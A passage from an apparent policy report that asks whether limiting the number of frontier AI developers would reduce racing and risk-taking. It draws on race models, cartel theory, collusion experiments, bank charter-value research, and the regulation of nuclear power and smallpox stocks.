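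The other player's behaviour mattered more. In a regression that controlled for the players' positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the competitor had just chosen it. The evidence is weaker for the explanation in the paper's title, fear of falling behind. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe competitor, the estimated odds rose slightly with each extra step of lead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these tests, and they caution against treating the results as causal.

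For an entry limit, the experiment mainly shows that one rival can be enough to prompt risk-taking. More than half of the choices were Unsafe even when a winner who always chose Unsafe had a 90% chance of losing everything. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third or fourth would have increased risk-taking. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, which adopted more extreme policies than people did. The experiment also used a £2 prize and a setback that hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a race between AI developers involves billions of dollars and a disaster would hurt everyone.

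### Which rival leaves?

The averages in the first table treat all teams alike, but an entry limit acts on particular companies. Suppose four teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for D, and enmity is 1. A leads by 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. Removing one team always leaves three, but the effect depends on which one goes:

- If C or D leaves, A still leads B by 0.1, and the risk stays at 90 per cent.
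- If B leaves, A's lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent.
- If A leaves, B leads C by 0.3 and the risk falls to 70 per cent.

Newcomers usually start at the back, so keeping one out is most like removing D. It would reduce the risk only if the newcomer would later have caught up. Developers at the real frontier can catch up quickly, as Google did when it jumped from seventh place to first in the autumn of 2026. An entry limit would therefore help by keeping out future close challengers, but it would be hard to know in advance which applicants would become one.

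Mergers can raise the risk, the opposite of what AI Impacts hopes for. If B and C merged and their joint capability rose to 0.87, A's lead would shrink to 0.03 and the risk would rise to 97 per cent, even though there would be one team fewer. A merger between A and B would be much safer, but it is the one competition authorities would be most likely to oppose.

It's also unclear how much protection a given lead provides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries. If both hold back, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology itself. A lead equal to σ gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning, but if the uncertainty doubles, the same lead gives only 62 per cent. A developer that is well ahead on today's tests may still feel insecure if an unknown method could overturn the ranking.

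### Two rivals, or none

An entry limit in one country might leave a single American developer competing with a single Chinese one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that competition between the United States and China could already cause a race to the bottom on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two exactly equal and fully informed rivals take no precautions, because neither has a lead to give up for safety.

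Fudenberg and Koh show that two equal rivals don't have to race. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and either company can pause and resume at any time, so waiting doesn't immediately lose the race. What happens depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety:

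- If the danger is low, both companies race.
- If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

When the companies hold back and one is ahead, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and waits until safety or its rival catches up. Companies are more likely to hold back when safety progresses faster and when they are more patient. So two companies could race or wait, depending on factors other than their number.

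Models with two players can't show the effect of adding a third. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses two identical players and lists this as a limitation, since private companies and smaller states may also take part in the real race.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a sole developer is safe because it values avoiding a disaster, knows how to avoid one and loses nothing by waiting. A real developer might fail to meet any of these conditions. Testing costs money, a delayed product earns nothing, and the developer could honestly underestimate the danger. In Gan's model, labs that set a common pace still accept a 4.1 per cent risk of catastrophe because they weigh only their own stakes, not what customers and the rest of the public would lose. A monopolist with the same priorities would presumably do much the same. Evidence from banking and other industries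 can help to show whether companies with little competition are more careful in practice.

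## Do fewer developers find it easier to agree and to keep an agreement?

Even two rivals can race, so the case for an entry limit also depends on whether a few developers could agree to be careful and keep their word. Competition authorities worry about cooperation among a few sellers, who can agree to keep prices high or get the same result without communicating. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of when this works, and according to *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), it remains central to merger policy in most, if not all, competition regimes. Authorities block some mergers to prevent the kind of cooperation that supporters of an entry limit hope for.

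Cooperation on safety can look very similar to collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that developers test one another's models, share reports of accidents and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. It lists limits on output and exchanges of sensitive information as possible antitrust problems, and a pause would probably need both. A cartel restricts sales to raise prices and a pacing agreement restricts speed to gain time, but in both, each member may do best if all the others hold back and it doesn't.

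### How patient do the members have to be?

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the standard condition for a price agreement to last. Suppose n equal companies sell the same product, compete repeatedly and agree on a high price. They split a total profit of 1 equally in each period. Each company values profit in the next period at δ times the same profit today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

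1. A company that keeps the agreement earns 1/n in every period. This is worth (1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or 1/(n(1 − δ)).
2. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1 immediately.
3. The others respond with a price war, and the cheat earns nothing from then on.
4. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

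The minimum weight is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. A larger group is harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. As in the race models, removing a company has the largest effect when there are few to begin with. Going from three companies to two lowers the minimum by a quarter, while going from nine to eight lowers it by less than 2 per cent.

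These minimums are easier to meet than they look. If a period is one year, a company that can borrow at 10 per cent gives next year's profit a weight of 0.91, which is enough to sustain an agreement among ten companies. Developers would be much less patient if they expected the race to end soon. Ivaldi and colleagues add to the model a probability ρ that, in any period, one company's innovation drives the others out of the market. The condition for two companies becomes δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 0.5, and the same reasoning gives δ(1 − ρ) ≥ (n − 1)/n for n companies.

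At 10 per cent interest, an agreement could hold among at most five companies if the chance of such an innovation were 10 per cent per year, among at most three if it were 20 per cent, and not even between two if it were 50 per cent. So the number of developers could matter a lot if they expect a decisive breakthrough within five or ten years, but hardly at all if they expect it next year.

Agreements are also easier to keep when companies are similar. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a company with lower costs or a better product has less to fear from a price war. If two companies share the market equally and one has a cost advantage worth a quarter of its profit margin, the minimum weight they must place on future profits rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same increase as adding a third company. Giving the stronger company a larger market share solves only part of the problem.

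This conflicts with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a large lead lets the leader be careful. If a licensing authority admitted one strong developer and several weak ones, the leader would be safer on its own but would also depend less on an agreement. If it admitted equally strong developers, they would find an agreement easier to keep, but if the agreement collapsed, they would be in the closest possible race.

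### How would the others notice a cheat?

The calculation so far assumes that everyone notices cheating at once. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) instead assumes that members cut prices in secret. A seller who loses customers to a rival may have been cheated or may just have been unlucky. The introduction to Stigler's theory compares this to a game of dice. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when 15 would be normal, can't be sure of cheating, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should suspect it.

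In one of Stigler's examples, 100 regular buyers return to the same seller nine times out of ten unless somebody cuts prices. Each seller suspects a rival only after losing more buyers to it than chance would explain. With two sellers, one that cheats can increase its sales by about 4 per cent before the other becomes suspicious. With ten sellers, it can gain about 5 per cent from each of its nine rivals, nearly 50 per cent in all. The nine can reduce this to about 29 per cent by pooling what they know, although one of them may be cheating too.

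False alarms also make agreements harder to keep. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which sellers can't see one another's prices and demand sometimes disappears for a while. To deter cheating, colluding sellers must start a price war whenever sales collapse, even if nobody has cheated, because they can't tell cheating from low demand. In this model, two companies can't keep an agreement if demand disappears more than half the time. Developers would face a similar difficulty when a rival's model suddenly improved, because they might not know whether the rival had broken the agreement or had a good idea.

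Stigler also offers some data, though he admits they aren't strong support. Among 17 American industries in the 1950s, he found no relationship between concentration and profits when the concentration index was below 0.25, or 2,500 on the scale used in the US merger guidelines. Four equal companies would score 2,500, and nine would score about 1,100.

### Who would join?

Stigler and Ivaldi and colleagues mostly ask whether members will keep an agreement. Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, asks whether companies will join one, and answers in the paper's subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many". The model assumes that nobody can break an agreement after signing it. It has three stages:

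- Each company decides whether to take part in negotiations, without knowing what the others will decide.
- Those that take part can agree on binding limits to how much each will sell.
- Every company then chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise.

In Selten's units, a cartel of all n companies earns 1/4 in total, so each member earns 1/(4n). A company that stays out while the others limit their sales earns 1/16, because it benefits from their high price without limiting its own sales as much. With four companies, each cartel member also earns 1/16, so none gains by leaving. With five, each member earns only 1/20, so a company would earn more by staying out.

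With more than four companies, each joins with a certain probability, and often too few join. The chance that a useful agreement forms is 22 per cent with five companies, about 1 per cent with six, and less than 0.1 per cent with nine.

The exact dividing line depends on simple assumptions about costs and demand, and Selten expects it to differ in other markets. The result also assumes that identical companies behave identically. If companies could settle in advance who stays out, larger groups could reach partial agreements. Nine companies could support an agreement among six, but the six would earn only about 4 per cent more than with no agreement, while the three outsiders would earn 56 per cent more. Selten doubts this would happen, because no company has more reason than another to accept the worse position.

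The table below combines the results of the three theories. The last column adds up the gains from each rival in Stigler's example with 100 buyers.

| Companies | Minimum weight on the next period | Chance of an agreement in Selten's model | Extra sales a cheat can hide in Stigler's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 100% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 100% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 22% | 22% |
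| 10 | 0.90 | less than 0.01% | 49% |

An agreement among the three developers that Goldstein and Salib place at the very front looks feasible on all three measures, while one among all nine frontier developers looks hard to start and police.

### Markets in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested how the number of companies affects collusion by paying people to run imaginary companies. In the usual design, each participant chooses how much to produce in each round, and the price falls as total production rises. In theory, a cartel in a market like Selten's would produce half as much as a perfectly competitive industry, two companies acting independently would produce two-thirds as much, and five would produce five-sixths. Total production below the level predicted for independent companies is a sign of collusion.

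Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two to five companies in a common set-up. Markets with two companies showed some collusion, and those with three tended to produce the independent amount. Those with four or five were never collusive and typically produced at least the independent amount. In these experiments, the line between few and many was lower than Selten's.

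Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds, which gave people a long time to learn to cooperate. Markets with two companies slowly became collusive, as in earlier work. No market with four companies became permanently collusive, and average production in the four-company markets stayed above the independent level.

Other experiments show a more gradual effect. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found more collusion with four companies than with six, and more with two than with four. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found collusion more often with two companies than with three, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among the managers who took part.

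Both results come from markets where participants couldn't talk to one another. Frontier developers can meet, publish commitments and sign documents, so the experiments probably underestimate what a larger group could achieve. They are better evidence about whether developers would hold back without any agreement, and they give little reason to expect that four or more would.

### Where the comparison with cartels fails

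Price cartels survive because members can punish a cheat in the next period. If one developer could win the race permanently by breaking an agreement, the others could not punish it. Suppose n equal developers each have a 1/n chance of winning if everyone keeps the agreement, and a developer that secretly speeds up wins with probability q. A developer then gains by speeding up if q is greater than 1/n. With two developers, a cheat would need a better than 50 per cent chance of winning, but with nine it would need only about 11 per cent. This leaves out the danger of a disaster, which would reduce the value of cheating. A smaller group would still help, but only because each member would have a better chance of winning under the agreement.

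Ivaldi and colleagues describe something similar in industries that build large factories. If a company breaks an agreement by building a plant, the others have to accept it, since the company won't tear the plant down. In a case from the paper industry, the economist K.-U. Kühn found no scope for collusion when demand was constant and factories never wore out. If demand grows quickly or equipment wears out quickly, companies keep building and have more chances to retaliate.

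Computing power for AI fits this second description fairly well, because demand is growing and chips become outdated within years. An agreement to limit new data centres might therefore be easier to maintain than an agreement not to train a particular model. Leads at the frontier have also been short so far, and a developer that cheats can still be punished if its lead lasts only a few months. That would change if a leading model sped up its developer's research so much that nobody else could ever catch up.

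Training is also harder to observe than prices. A seller must eventually tell customers its prices, but a developer can train a model for months without offering it to anybody. The large data centre it uses may also be running other models at the same time. A developer that hid a violation for six months could gain a lead nearly as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

Stigler's reasoning about secrets can also apply to AI developers. If each customer who knows about a price cut has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it to a rival, the chance that the rival finds out is 63 per cent with 100 customers and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. A major training run involves hundreds of employees and suppliers, so at the same 1 per cent, rivals would probably learn of it. A decision to shorten safety tests by three weeks might be known to ten people, which would make the chance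 of a leak about 10 per cent. Even if outsiders knew all the facts, they could disagree about whether the shorter tests were adequate.

Economists therefore tend to doubt that agreements about research will work. Stigler gives the direction of research as an example of a choice with no clear best policy for rivals to agree on. Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because projects are uncertain, slow and hard to monitor. Developers would have the best chance of keeping an agreement about something countable, such as the amount of computing power in a training run, though one could infer little from that amount about how carefully they used it.

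In some ways, a safety agreement is easier to keep than a cartel. Cartels usually have to hide from the authorities, so they can't use the best ways of enforcing their agreements. Stigler thinks the ideal method is to fix each member's share of the market and inspect its output, which legal cartels commonly do. Developers with official permission could similarly limit their computing power and place auditors in one another's data centres.

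A developer that cuts safety work also might cause a disaster that destroys it along with everyone else, a risk that a price-cutter doesn't take. Felstead hopes that cooperation would give each developer a stake in the others' commitments. But developers disagree about the danger, and the one that worries least has the least reason to keep its commitments.

### Would holdouts undo the agreement?

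Suppose the three leading American developers signed a pacing agreement and kept it. The other developers, especially Chinese ones and those that publish open-weight models, could continue at full speed while the members slowed down.

Epoch AI measured lags of seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight ones, which give a rough idea of how long the members would stay ahead. The four-month figure, which is more recent, may be the better guide because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the members stopped completely and the holdouts kept advancing at the frontier's old pace, open-weight developers would catch up in four months and Chinese developers in seven. If the members went at half speed, catching up would take eight and fourteen months.

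The falling cost of reaching a given capability, which Goldstein and Salib emphasise, makes it harder to keep holdouts away. If the cost of matching a given model halved every eight months, for example, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two. The members could keep the newest level of capability to themselves for a while, but many more companies could afford each older level. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall at the same rate, as Hausenloy and colleagues recognised.

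The possibility of entry also gives members more reason to break an agreement, because they have less to lose if a new competitor may soon ruin it anyway. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that two companies can sustain collusion only if they value the next period's profits at no less than 1/(2 − μ) of this period's, where μ is the probability that a competitor enters. With a 50 per cent chance of entry, the minimum is 0.67, the same as for three companies with no threat of entry. The paper concludes that collusion can't last without barriers to entry. A pacing agreement would therefore need something like an entry limit, unless companies outside it had their own reasons to slow down.

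Supporters of a small club have two main replies. The first is that governments could control the supply of chips. Frontier training needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments made these suppliers sell only to members, holdouts would struggle to train at the frontier however good their methods were.

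Chips could also be a reward for joining. In Selten's model, the fifth company stays out because an outsider earns 1/16 and a member only 1/20. If the members could reduce an outsider's profit by 20 per cent, for example by withholding supplies, staying out would no longer be more profitable than joining. With nine companies, they would have to reduce it by 56 per cent.

The evidence for chip controls is mixed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the average lag of seven months arose almost entirely under these restrictions. They may have made the lag longer, but they didn't stop Moonshot and Z AI from joining the top six of the Intelligence Index in July 2026. Tighter controls might work better, but they would also give China a stronger reason to produce its own chips, and they can't take back an open-weight model that people have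 already downloaded.

The other reply is that outsiders who are too far behind don't affect how fast the leaders move. In the race model, a company two years behind makes no difference to the leader's safety. Many holdouts also learn from the leaders' published methods and released models, so they would slow down somewhat if the leaders did. On this view, the members don't have to stop every newcomer as long as they have enough of a lead to spend some of it on safety.

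This answers worries about small companies well, but it is less convincing for developers four to seven months behind. A club can use up its lead only once, and each month of extra testing brings the nearest holdout a month closer unless that holdout slows down too. If the main risk comes from the first model to reach a new level of capability, a few extra months at that point could be very valuable. But if any careless developer that reaches the level later can cause a similar disaster, the club only postpones the problem.

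Inviting the closest holdouts to join, including the Chinese ones, could increase membership from three to as many as nine, spread over two rival countries, and the agreement would lose most of the advantage of being small. A small group might hold together for months or perhaps a few years with strict chip controls, but the developers it excluded are the most likely to undermine it.

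## Has limited competition made firms more careful in other industries?

The race models assume that a developer with no close rival will use its freedom to be careful. Governments have limited the number of banks, nuclear operators and smallpox laboratories, partly for safety, so we can check this assumption against what the protected organisations did. Banking has by far the best data. The nuclear and smallpox histories are single cases, but they involve a fear of mass death, which is closer to people's worries about AI than lost savings are.

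### Why a protected bank might gamble less

For much of the twentieth century, US law limited competition among banks. Many states restricted new branches, federal law kept bank groups from buying banks in other states, and Regulation Q capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. These limits made a charter, the licence to run a bank, valuable. Charter value (or franchise value) is the value today of the future profits a bank expects if it stays in business. The owners lose this value if the bank fails.

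Without something to lose, the owners of an insured bank have a reason to gamble. If risky loans pay off, they keep the profit, and if the loans fail, the deposit insurer repays the customers. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turn this into a simple condition. A bank that holds no capital of its own chooses the safe asset if

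extra profit from gambling this year ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V

where θ is the probability that the gamble succeeds, δ is again the weight on next year's profit, and V is the value of all its profits if it always plays safe. The right-hand side is the charter value the bank can expect to lose by gambling.

Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits. Safe loans return 110. Risky loans return 115 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise, an average of 108.5, so they are the worse investment overall. Let δ be 0.9. The choice then depends on how much competition forces the bank to pay its depositors:

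- If it pays them 103, safe loans earn 7 a year and V is 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70. Gambling earns 12 nine times out of ten, or 10.8 on average, which is 3.8 more. The expected loss of charter value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 70 = 6.3, so the bank plays safe.
- If it pays them 107, safe loans earn 3 a year and V is only 30. Gambling earns 7.2 on average, which is 4.2 more, and the expected loss of charter value is 2.7. The bank gambles.

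The switch comes at 105.5. Competition shrinks the profits at risk and also makes gambling more attractive, since a bank that fails never pays the higher interest it promised.

The bank's owners would make the same choice if the failed loans returned nothing instead of 50 and the insurer lost twice as much. Charter value makes a firm careful about its own survival, which benefits the public only to the extent that public losses coincide with the firm's failure.

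Hellmann and colleagues also doubt that limiting entry is enough. Fewer banks would earn higher profits, but each could still offer higher interest to win depositors from the others, and a bank that planned to gamble would have the strongest reason to do so. They prefer a ceiling on deposit rates and a requirement that banks risk some of their own capital. If new banks could enter cheaply and erode profits, they suggest a licence fee high enough to discourage entry. An entry limit for AI would have the same weakness, since a handful of licensed developers could still spend their protected profits on racing each other.

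Capital requirements make banks more careful by putting their own money at risk, but capital is expensive, so the requirements also lower the future profits that banks would lose by failing. For sufficiently patient banks, the second effect is stronger, and a higher requirement makes gambling more tempting. Costly safety rules could similarly reduce the profits that an entry limit is supposed to protect, making AI developers less cautious, although rules that directly forbid the dangerous action would matter more than this side effect.

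### What happened when US banks lost their protection

Federal deposit insurance had encouraged banks to take risks since the 1930s, yet serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. To explain the delay, Keeley (1990) hypothesized in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that growing competition had reduced banks' charter values, and that banks responded by holding less capital and riskier assets. Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1970 and 1986.

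The timing of US bank failures fits this explanation. According to *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996), Keeley documented falling charter values from the 1950s to the 1970s, and in the 1980s an average of almost 100 US banks failed each year, the highest rate in fifty years. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, did worse. Rising interest rates wiped out much of their capital when competition had already reduced their charter value, and many then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses at $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of US economic output.

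Demsetz and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in newer data, with 938 yearly observations of more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured charter value as the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, so a company worth $520 million with assets that would cost $500 million to replace scores 1.04. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week.

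Companies with low charter value were riskier than those with high charter value in every year except 1989, when the two groups were about equal. The relationship held in regressions that controlled for size, local economic growth and fixed differences between companies. Companies with high charter value made about as many risky loans as the others, but they spread their lending more widely and held more capital.

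This is decent evidence that banks with more to lose take fewer risks. It is weaker evidence for limiting entry, because charter value can also come from good management or long relationships with borrowers, and a well-run bank may be both valuable and careful without government protection. Demsetz and colleagues think protection had become a less important source of charter value by the period of the study.

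Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the effect also faded among US banks between 1986 and 2003. Charter value restrained risk early in the period, when the average bank had little of it, but less so later, although average charter values had risen substantially. Furlong and Kwan link the change to higher capital and to supervisors and creditors who made risk-taking more expensive. Charter value seems to have mattered most where regulation was weak.

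However, Furlong and Kwan also report that loan losses fell when states let banks open branches throughout the state, apparently because better banks grew at the expense of worse ones. Some of the competitors that deregulation brought in were more careful than the banks they displaced, so an entry limit would protect careless incumbents along with careful ones.

Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, offer another explanation for even the calm before the 1980s. They credit the decades of stability after 1933 to deposit insurance, which removed most customers' reason to rush to withdraw their money. They also stress that strong individual banks don't guarantee a stable system, since a panic can spread among previously sound banks.

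### Could protection make banks riskier?

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) called the evidence "mixed" and proposed a mechanism by which competition makes banks safer. A bank with few competitors charges borrowers higher interest rates. Those borrowers then need riskier projects to make borrowing worthwhile, so more of them default. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which banks can also hold a riskless asset.

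Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, point out that this result depends on all loans failing together. If only some fail, the bank covers the losses with interest from the rest, and competition reduces that interest. Competition therefore makes a bank's borrowers safer but leaves the bank with less income to cover losses.

In their model, a bank that charges interest r and loses 45 per cent of each failed loan survives as long as the share of failed loans stays below r/(r + 0.45). With their illustrative values, the formulas give these results for three interest rates:

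| Interest charged above the deposit rate | Average share of loans that fail | Share of failures the bank can survive | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 53% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 12.5% |

Few competitors correspond to the top row and many to the bottom row. The relation between competition and failure is therefore U-shaped, and in the benchmark case the chance of failure is lowest with three banks. Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose the numbers to show the possible shapes, not to be realistic, and other values put the minimum at one bank or at more than 100, so the benchmark result doesn't support having three frontier developers. The U-shape remains when they add charter value to the model, and when banks compete on interest rates instead of the amount they lend.

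Data from Spain are consistent with parts of this. Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, found a nonlinear relation between market concentration and risk. When they measured market power directly, by how far banks' prices exceeded their costs, the results favoured the charter-value theory for loans but not for deposits. Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2020), in *How does bank competition affect credit risk?*, studied individual loans to Spanish companies from 1992 to 2007 and found that credit risk fell as competition increased. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Martinez-Miera and Repullo also expect competition to make loans safer, even though the bank itself may still be more likely to fail.

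Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism has no obvious counterpart in AI, since it depends on borrowers who take risks to cover high interest rates. The argument that competition leaves banks a thinner cushion against losses does have one, because a developer with narrow margins has less money for testing. But the banking literature doesn't show whether a developer with wide margins would spend the extra money on testing or on larger training runs.

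### Nuclear energy: a monopoly and then a licence

The United States began its nuclear energy industry as a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of the country's fissile material and of the plants that made it. Companies could operate those plants as contractors but couldn't own a power reactor. Congress mainly wanted to keep control of the bomb and its secrets.

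The monopoly didn't make the AEC especially careful. In December 1949, its Hanford site in Washington state deliberately released around 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment connected with detecting Soviet nuclear plants. This was hundreds of times the amount that escaped in the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. In March 1954, the bomb in the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

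The AEC had no rival at home, but it was in an arms race with the Soviet Union, so these cases don't show how a monopolist behaves without any rivals. They are a fair warning about a single national AI project, which would probably have a foreign rival too. Secrecy made things worse, since people living near Hanford couldn't object to the 1949 release when the public didn't learn of it until 1986.

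The monopoly also did not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Britain had worked on the wartime bomb project, but the 1946 act cut it off from American information, and it tested its own bomb in 1952. Britain might have built one anyway, but losing access to that information gave it another reason to.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had the conflicting jobs of promoting the new industry and policing it. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. When an update in the mid-1960s pointed to even worse consequences, the AEC kept it from the public until 1973. Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which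 opened in January 1975.

The same conflict could arise with a licensing authority for AI, particularly if the government also relied on the few licensed developers for defence or economic growth. Keeping the number small would make each one harder to punish, because suspending one of three developers would shut down a third of the industry, compared with about 1 per cent for one of ninety operators.

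The 1954 act also tried to keep licences from creating private monopolies. It required the AEC to get the Justice Department's advice on competition before licensing commercial reactors. For years the AEC avoided this by licensing power reactors as research projects, until Congress closed the loophole in 1970. Some reviews then led to licence conditions that required a large utility to sell smaller ones a share of the plant or let them use its transmission lines. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the reviews for new applications, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had argued that they duplicated the work of other authorities. Ordinary antitrust law continued to apply.

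These reviews show that a government can restrict who runs a dangerous technology and still protect competition. They gave outsiders access to the electricity, though they didn't increase the number of companies that ran reactors by much. A similar rule for AI would require licensed developers to sell access to their models on fair terms. It would help customers and companies that build products, but not a company that wanted to train its own frontier model.

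Later changes in the electricity market come closest to testing whether protection from competition makes operators careful. Most US reactors originally belonged to utilities with regional monopolies and regulated prices. From the late 1990s, about half of them passed to companies that sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales while output rose.

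A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an operator that sells its power at market prices has a financial reason to prevent faults. This supports the idea behind charter value, that firms protect profits they could lose, but not the claim that firms must be shielded from competition to earn such profits. The plants were also strictly inspected throughout.

### Smallpox: from dozens of laboratories to two

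The smallpox virus is the clearest case of limiting the number of holders for safety alone, because there was little commercial interest in it. By the mid-1970s, the World Health Organization (WHO) had nearly eradicated the disease, and the remaining danger was shifting to the dozens of laboratories that kept samples. The WHO asked these laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over.

In the summer of 1978, almost a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker caught the disease and died. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England and worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. Her mother also caught it but survived. Investigators never settled how the virus reached Parker. An official inquiry concluded that it travelled through an air duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

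The laboratory was already due to close at the end of 1978, partly because the WHO wanted as few laboratories as possible to handle the virus. It had apparently stepped up its experiments to finish in time. Limiting numbers can cause a rush when those who will be excluded know the date. An AI licensing scheme announced a year in advance would give unlicensed developers a similar reason to train their largest models before the deadline.

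After Parker's death, the remaining laboratories gave up their stocks faster, and by 1984 only two authorised laboratories were left, in Atlanta and Moscow (Russia later moved its stock to Siberia). The WHO inspects both and must approve their research. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, so on the most important measure the consolidation has worked.

It has not worked perfectly, though. On July 1, 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The official count of two sites had therefore been wrong for three decades, and the uncounted vials were in a country that ran one of the authorised laboratories.

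One of the trusted holders was responsible for the more serious failure. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox by the tonne as a weapon while its Moscow laboratory was an authorised centre. Reducing the number of holders made the remaining ones easier to watch, but gave the WHO no information about what a government did elsewhere.

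### How AI compares

The three cases differ from one another and from AI in who bears the losses from a failure, whether anyone can inspect the protected organisation, and whether others can copy the hazard.

| Case | Who bears the loss | Can outsiders inspect? | Can others copy the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected banks | Owners lose the charter, insurers and taxpayers pay much of the rest | Yes, although loans are hard to value | Yes, unregulated companies offer similar products |
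| US nuclear plants | The operator loses the plant, but the law limits what it owes others | Yes, with inspectors based at each plant | With difficulty, because fissile material is scarce |
| Smallpox laboratories | Staff and the public | Yes, at the two known sites | Yes, from hidden samples or, increasingly, from DNA |
| Frontier AI developers | Mostly the public, unless the law says otherwise | Only partly | Yes, once a model's parameters are public or stolen |

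A failed bank loses its charter because a regulator closes it. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a regulator checks every bank's accounts each period and closes any that can't repay its depositors. A nuclear operator is punished more directly, because an accident can destroy its reactor. The reactor destroyed at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months. But Congress had decided in 1957 that the risk to the public was too large for private companies to bear, and capped compensation for one accident at $560 million, a small fraction of the $7 billion estimated in the Atomic Energy Commission's own study.

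An AI developer would not automatically lose anything comparable. If criminals used its model to attack a power grid, the model would still work, and the developer could keep selling it unless a court or regulator intervened. Without the threat of intervention, the right-hand side of the bank's condition would be close to zero, however few rivals the developer had.

Charter value also depends on patience, and the threat of a breakthrough reduces patience here as it does in a cartel. If the chance of a breakthrough is one in five each year, the protected bank's δ in the example above falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Its future profits are then worth only 25, and the expected loss from gambling falls to 1.8, so the bank gambles to gain the 3.8. Many people at frontier developers expect changes of that size within a few years. A developer may also see a gamble, such as an early release or a faster training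 run, as the way to win its future profits, whereas the protected bank can already expect them.

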